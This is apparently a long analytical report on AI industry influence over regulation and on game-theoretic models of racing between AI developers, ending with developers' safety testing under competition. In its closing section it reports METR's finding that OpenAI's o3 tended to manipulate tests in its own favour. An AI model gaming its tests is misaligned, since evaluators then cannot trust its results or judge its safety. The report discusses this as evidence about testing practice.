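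These are informed opinions, not measurements of influence. Interviewees may have mentioned some channels only because the list reminded them. People at the companies might have described the same meetings differently. The interviews also took place before AI money became a large force in American elections.

The available figures on lobbying show that industry has more access to policymakers than other groups do. According to Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI-related issues in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI that year with the AI industry. But these figures count a lobbyist seeking research funding the same as one trying to defeat a safety bill, and they can't show what officials would have decided without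 the meetings.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The articles came from around the time of the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances. The two most common groups of patterns were attempts to shape the debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The arguments that most often accompanied the patterns were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

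The count of 249 can include attempts at influence that changed no rules. A chief executive who tells a summit that regulation stifles innovation could add to the total even if no minister acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no company to protect, make a similar argument against licensing AI. A company that breaks copyright law could also be counted, though it has not changed the law. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers add that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens losing their say. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than their data can support.

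The third study tested one route to capture. When an American agency considers a new rule, it usually opens a file called a docket, where anyone can submit written comments that the agency must consider before it decides. Some legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited.

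Tran and colleagues' findings suggest that companies were not flooding agencies with evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws and government documents two to three times as often as individual companies, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to the associations that represent them. Commenters of all kinds cited their own work, and 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

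Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, but they point out that companies have far more influence than other groups through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Counting citations may also miss the information that gives companies their biggest advantage. A developer can describe how its own model works without citing anyone, and nobody outside the company can check the description.

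The study also couldn't test whether comments changed any rules, because many of the dockets have not led to any. Research on other subjects gives mixed answers. Tran and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others showing that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies changed nothing in the binding text about two thirds of the times they mentioned a comment. The results of Tran and colleagues' own study give reason to doubt that companies get their way by sending agencies large numbers of references, but they don't show what companies achieve in private meetings.

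### Money in the 2026 elections

The experts who thought in early 2024 that donations mattered little might answer differently now. Two rival groups, both funded mostly by people in technology, spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation of AI, while Public First wants stricter rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. NDTV Profit published the figures below shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

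| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, winners | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

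Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean it spent its money better. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect 42 winners even if it spends nothing. To learn what the money achieved, one would have to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

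Supporting a candidate who is sure to win can still be useful to a donor, because the winner may later listen to the donor, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Many of the other candidates it supported had little record on AI, so it isn't clear how they will vote.

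The Manhattan primary was a more direct contest. Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, ran for the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress and lost in June. NDTV Profit calls his defeat possibly Leading the Future's most prominent achievement. Other legislators may have taken it as a warning. But Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him, so greater spending alone can't explain the result.

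The victory also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman, who had given it $25 million earlier in the year, cancelled a second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said he wouldn't give again. In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two other state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's support. Legislators deciding whether to write an AI law have now seen two colleagues who did so win and one lose.

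Public First also complicates any claim about what "the industry" wants, because a leading AI developer helped pay for its campaign for stricter rules.

### Why it is easier to block a law

Money and access are more useful to opponents of a law than to its supporters. Suppose an AI safety bill has to get through a House committee, the full House, the Senate and the president's office, and has a 70 per cent chance at each step it reaches. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Supporters who make one step certain raise that chance only to 34 per cent, while opponents who block one step reduce it to zero.

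In reality the steps influence each other, but opponents still need to win at only one of them. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome determined opposition. Democrats will have 56 seats in January 2027, so they will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. A spokesman for Leading the Future also said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes, NDTV Profit reported.

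It is hard to blame lobbying for any particular bill's failure, since most bills fail anyway. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered everything from school curricula to cybersecurity, so as a single bill it would have needed to go through as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills got through one committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called this "a frustratingly slow process". Companies didn't need to do anything to slow it down, and at least some of them supported the draft.

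The steps required to pass a bill favor whoever prefers the existing law. Where no rules exist, that is usually the companies. But once a state has passed an AI law, companies that want Congress to override it have to get a bill through the same steps.

### Preemption of state AI laws

The technology industry wants federal AI rules to override state laws, which is called preemption, because it would rather follow one set of rules than 50. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

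A single federal standard isn't necessarily a weak one. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, said at a debate in December 2026 that preemption for its own sake was not the goal, and that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the forum post *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) claims that the AI companies other than Anthropic supported preemption even without adequate federal rules to replace the state laws. If so, they were willing to have no rules where states had written some, and compliance costs would explain only part of their position.

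Their first attempt in Congress failed. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and Republicans put a version of the ban into a large budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Another attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

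President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order can pressure states, but it can't repeal their laws. Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the order was not enough to block state regulation. Butler runs a privacy group that campaigns against preemption, but events have mostly supported his argument. By June 2026, the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

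In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the White House opposed a new federal AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. The proposal would have let states keep their general laws, such as those that protect children and consumers.

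The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June offered more in return. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names two industry associations that supported the draft, and lists consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO among the critics of its preemption clause.

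It is hard to say whether that exchange would have hurt the public. People in California, New York and Illinois, which have laws on the most advanced AI, could have lost some protection. But people in most other states would have gained federal audits where they had nothing, and a model built in California can harm someone in Ohio. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group considered the plan too weak for the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

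Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and formally introduced it on 23 July. It would have barred states from placing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which means that federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. Companies would then have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones, which is close to the patchwork of rules they wanted to avoid.

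The industry spent a year and a half seeking preemption from Congress and still doesn't have it, even though the president was on its side for most of that time. Companies certainly tried to influence Congress, but the result doesn't show that they captured it. The industry has lost in the states too. In May 2026, the CCIA asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it.

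In Utah, Fiefia proposed a bill in 2026 that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate. According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew it and plans to try again.

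The administration's letter probably helped to stop the bill. Companies may have asked for the letter, but the administration also had its own reason to object, since it believes that state rules get in the way of American dominance in AI. It might have sent the same letter without any lobbying.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating against people in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It never took full effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase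 State AI* (2026).

The change probably leaves people less protected against discrimination, which is a present harm to individuals rather than a catastrophe. Telling applicants that a program will assess them doesn't make the program fair. They may have no other employer to go to, and they can't see how the program treated everyone else. The new law could still be defensible if the old law's tests would have cost small businesses a lot while catching few biased systems, but Colorado replaced the old law before anyone could learn how well the tests worked.

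The evidence about influence is thinner. xAI wanted to stop the law, and Colorado weakened it while the company's lawsuit was pending. But the federal government was also suing, and a state has more to fear from the Justice Department than from xAI. Polis had also expressed reservations about the law when he signed it in 2024, long before either lawsuit, so he and the legislature might have rewritten it without any pressure. Showing capture would require evidence of what companies asked Colorado's legislators for and whether those requests changed the text.

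### The European Union's AI Act

Companies lobbied over the EU's AI Act for years. In 2022 and 2023, they fought to keep general-purpose models out of the law. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies also tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing power threshold above which a model would count as advanced. A higher threshold would have left fewer models under the strictest rules.

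Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was known in office as a critic of the technology industry. He later became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI start-up, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from the Act's requirements. His case shows how an official's contacts can become useful to a company. The French government may not have needed persuading, though, since it had its own reasons to want a successful French AI developer.

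The lobbying had mixed results. Companies failed to get general-purpose models excluded from the final Act, but they may have done better with the code of practice, which explains how developers of such models can meet their duties. Birhane and colleagues report a claim that each draft of the code was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Industry took part in the drafting. But the drafters had a reason to soften the code even without lobbying, because it is voluntary and a strict version would have protected nobody if no developer signed it.

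The EU then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or later. Companies had been urging the EU to "simplify" the Act, and Birhane and colleagues accuse the European Commission of adopting this demand uncritically before the law had fully taken effect. They say the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation in October 2025.

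At least two other things could explain the delay. European leaders had become worried that their economies were falling behind those of the United States and China, and they could have worried about this without any lobbying. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were also late. If the rules had applied before the standards existed, companies might have spent a lot of money on paperwork that didn't protect anyone.

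But industry may be partly responsible for the late standards. Experts from companies do much of the work on technical standards, and one of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing it down. If so, companies helped create the problem that justified the delay. This is only one person's suspicion, and standards are often late for more ordinary reasons.

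The case that industry captured policymakers is stronger here than in Colorado, because companies made a public demand and the EU largely met it. Whether the public lost depends on how well the postponed rules would have protected people without the standards. Even someone who thinks a short delay was sensible could doubt that it needed to last until the end of 2027. But evidence is lacking that the Commission would have kept to the original dates if companies had not objected.

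### Chip sales to China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly so that China's military and AI developers can't use them to build dangerous systems. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, wanted to sell more of them there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, developed a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers.

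Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

This is the clearest match between what a company asked for and what it got. One man had a specific request and personal access to the person who could grant it, and the government then reversed its policy in his company's favour. The administration could approve the sales without Congress, so it faced none of the obstacles that stopped preemption.

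Trump may have had other reasons to allow the sales. Supporters argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will depend on American technology, and that a ban encourages China to build its own. This is a serious argument, and people with no financial stake in Nvidia have made it too. Trump also tends to like trade deals that bring money into the country, so Huang may only have told him what he already wanted to hear. But it is hard to believe that months of lobbying by the head of the world's leading AI chipmaker made no difference, and in this case the officials' own reasons seem less likely to have been enough without the lobbying.

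A second episode is harder to interpret. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, had smuggled chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department. Critics suspect that Nvidia got the investigation sidelined. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure, and passing a case to prosecutors can be a sign that officials take it seriously. In November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of companies that need special permission to buy American technology.

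How much harm the licences have done is uncertain. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. After a scandal involving Huang in November, members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter controls, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The Commerce Department also moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. If Congress passes the ban, the industry will have lost the policy within about a year of winning it.

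A policy can be against the public interest even if luck or a later reversal prevents the damage. Approving hundreds of thousands of chips for companies that the Pentagon associates with China's military looks like a bad decision by the government's own security standards, although the Pentagon may have listed some of those companies only after the approvals. The chip licences probably meet both parts of the test for capture. The delay of the EU's high-risk rules might also meet them, but it is unclear whether lobbying caused it. In Colorado the public probably lost some protection, but the case for industry influence rests mostly on timing. Preemption fails the test for now because the companies that wanted it have not persuaded Congress to pass it.

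## How competition can make careful actors take risks

A company that fails to weaken the rules may still take more risk than it would like, because it fears a rival will get ahead. Governments that compete over a powerful technology face the same pressure. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such races. In the simplest models, all the competitors fully understand the danger, so neither ignorance nor wishful thinking can explain why they take risks.

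### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

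A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s* × (1 − *e*).
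- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then expects about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore can't raise its safety level above *D*/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. It wouldn't go below *D*/*e*, because that would add risk to a race it was already winning. This matches the safety level that Armstrong and colleagues give for the leader. If *D*/*e* is above 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

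Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, worked out that the follower's safety settles at 1 − *e* times the leader's. The two scores are then equal, with the leader winning the tie, so the leader would lose if it added any precautions. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster | Risk if the leader alone adds precautions |
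|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 100% |

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that became slightly more careful would lose to a less careful team, and the risk would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. Even a leader with no enmity would keep racing, because it would prefer AI built with a safety of 0.4 to AI built with a safety of 0.2.

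Both teams would be better off if they took every precaution. The leader would still win and get 1 instead of 0.4, while the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, and would get almost 0.8. The leader would cut its safety to get back in front, the follower would cut again, and so on until the leader was down to 0.4.

A company makes a version of this argument when it says it must build dangerous AI because someone worse would otherwise build it first. The argument depends on the company having accurate information about its rivals. If the nearest rival is further behind than the company thinks, or would be just as careful, the company is taking unnecessary risks.

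### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does. For a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
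|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, this is because the top two teams tend to be more evenly matched. The average gap in capability between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety, because it might win without doing so. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are evenly matched both neglect safety.

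However, adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Making capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private when enmity is low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

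Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced the assumption that the highest score always wins with one in which luck also matters. They call a race more "decisive" the more reliably a small lead brings victory. They find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a team's chances. In one simulation with high enmity, publicity was more dangerous than secrecy only in races so decisive that a lead of 0.2 in score won at least about 77 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, publicity was safer because teams that discovered they were far apart competed less.

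This makes it hard to give general advice about whether AI developers should reveal how far they have got. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is better early on, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy near the end. Following that advice would require knowing how close the end is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. They think Khrushchev's unproven boast made the race worse, and that a leader who could prove a large lead might have discouraged it.

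The race to build the atomic bomb fits this account of decisiveness. Scientists published important results on nuclear fission while it was unclear whether a bomb was possible. As the United States grew more confident, it stopped publishing and spent far more. It went ahead with the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, but some remained worried until after the test.

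These examples are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. They also mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a German bomb can't explain those risks, though momentum or the wish to use the weapon might.

### Why racers might stop, or keep going

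A large enough risk might end a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Slowing down together is harder when the firms can hide their capabilities.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, additional firms shift the industry's resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

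This reasoning may explain why people who call AI gravely dangerous keep building it, which honest doubt does not explain. It also gives them a reason to want industry-wide rules other than crushing start-ups, the motive David Sacks attributes to Anthropic. But it doesn't show that any particular executive reasons this way, since one who wanted money or fame could give the same explanation.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to caution. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader could commit to complete safety before the follower chose. The follower would win with a safety of just under 0.8, so the risk would be about 20 per cent instead of 60. The leader's expected payoff would be about 0.4, the same as in the race. But once the follower had chosen, the leader could lower its own safety to slightly below 1,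 win and get nearly the full value of success. A follower that expected this would cut its safety further, so the commitment works only if the leader can't break it.

Rivals may find it easier to trade than to make promises. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Whether the pact holds depends partly on how far behind the laggard is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Stafford and Trager wrote with Allan Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap makes a race more dangerous if enmity is high. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap never makes a race more dangerous.

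Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and would all suffer if cooperation broke down. It also helps if each company would gain little by cheating and lose little if another cheated. In the worked example, both teams would gain from an agreement, but the follower could gain even more by cheating. Inspections could help by revealing the cheating early enough for the leader to respond.

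Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they consider this a pessimistic simplification. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling, because if every developer assumes that the others will cut corners, each has a reason to do so first.

### When regulation helps

Governments could try to end a race by punishing carelessness, but this can backfire if the danger is small. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Careless developers move faster than careful ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

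Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the prize is close. If everyone is careless, developers win prizes 1.5 times as quickly but keep only a fraction 1 − *p* of them, where *p* is the chance of a setback. The group does worse than if everyone were careful when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, so when *p* is above one third. But carelessness still spreads if *p* is below about 78 per cent, because a careful developer that races a careless one wins almost nothing.

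Regulation therefore helps in this model if the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, developers are careful anyway, and below it, rules hold back progress that would benefit the group. If the prize is far off, developers depend more on what they earn along the way, and careful ones do better.

The calculation counts only what developers win and lose, so it does not show that governments should tolerate a 30 per cent risk of disaster. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when developers shared the setback among themselves, but a disaster that also killed bystanders would justify rules at much lower probabilities.

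*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting developers sign binding safety pledges and punishing those who break them, to avoid punishing harmless developers. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that in these game-theoretic models, pledges greatly reduce unsafe behaviour where it is harmful without suppressing innovation where the risk is low. A real developer that intended to cut corners might refuse to sign, so governments or customers would have to give it a reason to do so.

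How a government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* considers paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. A regulator good enough to deter every violation would catch nobody and earn nothing, so regulators would stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying them unless they miss a violation they should have found.

### What people do when they race

Until recently, there was little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted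 at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

The player who had moved furthest won a prize of 100 points, or the two players shared it if they tied. But a winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it didn't. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results, and people in that group played unsafely somewhat more often.

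The clearest pattern, found in an analysis that wasn't planned in advance, was that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but the analysis can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafely, those who were ahead were more likely to do so again.

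The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. The danger also fell only on the person who took the risk, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger strangers. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that warns of AI risks, funded Han's work on the project.

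Role-playing games may reveal moves that a mathematical model leaves out, but their results are harder to interpret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on several years of running *Intelligence Rising*, in which participants act as the leaders of states and AI companies. As players came to know more about AI risks, the games focused more on the difficult problems of racing and coordination. But most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing China or Chinese companies. The facilitators also doubted that confident players portrayed their characters accurately. Such games are therefore poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

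### Whether the assumptions hold

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one winner takes a decisive prize. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. AI development may also have no end point, so that companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They would still be under pressure to cut corners, but losing one round would do them less harm.

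The assumption that coming first wins a decisive prize would look wrong if developers that reached a new capability months late still won as many customers as the first, or if different developers kept taking the lead. It would look more plausible if an early lead let one developer improve its AI so quickly that nobody could catch up. For states, it depends on whether being first would bring lasting military power or only a brief advantage.

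The assumption that safety work always slows developers down is also doubtful, because some of it makes an AI system more useful to customers. The assumption would be weakened if developers who did more safety work released equally capable systems just as quickly as others with similar money and talent. Even then, developers would do the profitable safety work first, and the model of competition would still apply to precautions with no commercial benefit, such as a six-week test of whether an AI system could help someone make a virus.

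A race could also increase the danger even if every team kept spending the same share of its resources on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster progress leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones arrive. Teams might therefore know less about how to make the winning system safe.

Finally, a disaster may also depend on the losers' choices. A developer in third place could lose control of a system while testing it, or let criminals steal it. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome, they found that both sides took fewer precautions, because being careful did less to protect either of them. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each side chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would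 have chosen complete safety in that case.

A serious accident at a trailing developer would be clear evidence against the assumption that only the winner matters, because it would mean that a careful leader couldn't keep everyone safe by winning. So would a case in which a leader released a dangerous system and other people's defences prevented a disaster. Such a case would support Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that society can limit the harm from a careless developer, and would mean that the percentages in the race model are too pessimistic.

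## What developers and governments did under competition

In the simplest race models, developers cut precautions when a rival gets close. Some events since 2025 fit this prediction. Several developers have weakened their safety policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that their actions may depend on what their rivals do. But both companies also interrupted training in 2026, which is hard to explain if competitive pressure always decides what developers do.

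### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In announcing the April 2025 revision of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

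A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model protects fewer people than before but annoys just as many legitimate users.

But the condition about overall risk still allows small increases to add up. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster. A second developer drops a safeguard, which raises the chance to 1.2 per cent, and says the increase is hardly meaningful. If three more developers do the same, the chance reaches 1.8 per cent, although each of the four could say it had added very little. The promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far its standards can fall still depends on the standards of the developer that is least careful.

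Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from competitors, but weak evidence that it gave in, since a company can keep such a clause for years without using it.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI's safety testing also drew complaints that spring. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI employees were worried about the speed of releases and lacked the time to complete tests properly. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, which tests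 AI models, had less time to test o3 and o4-mini, both released that month, than it had for an earlier model. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, which is a reason to test for longer.

OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Its framework relies partly on automated tests, which can be faster than tests by people, so a shorter review isn't necessarily less careful. But this doesn't address employees' claims that they couldn't finish the review.

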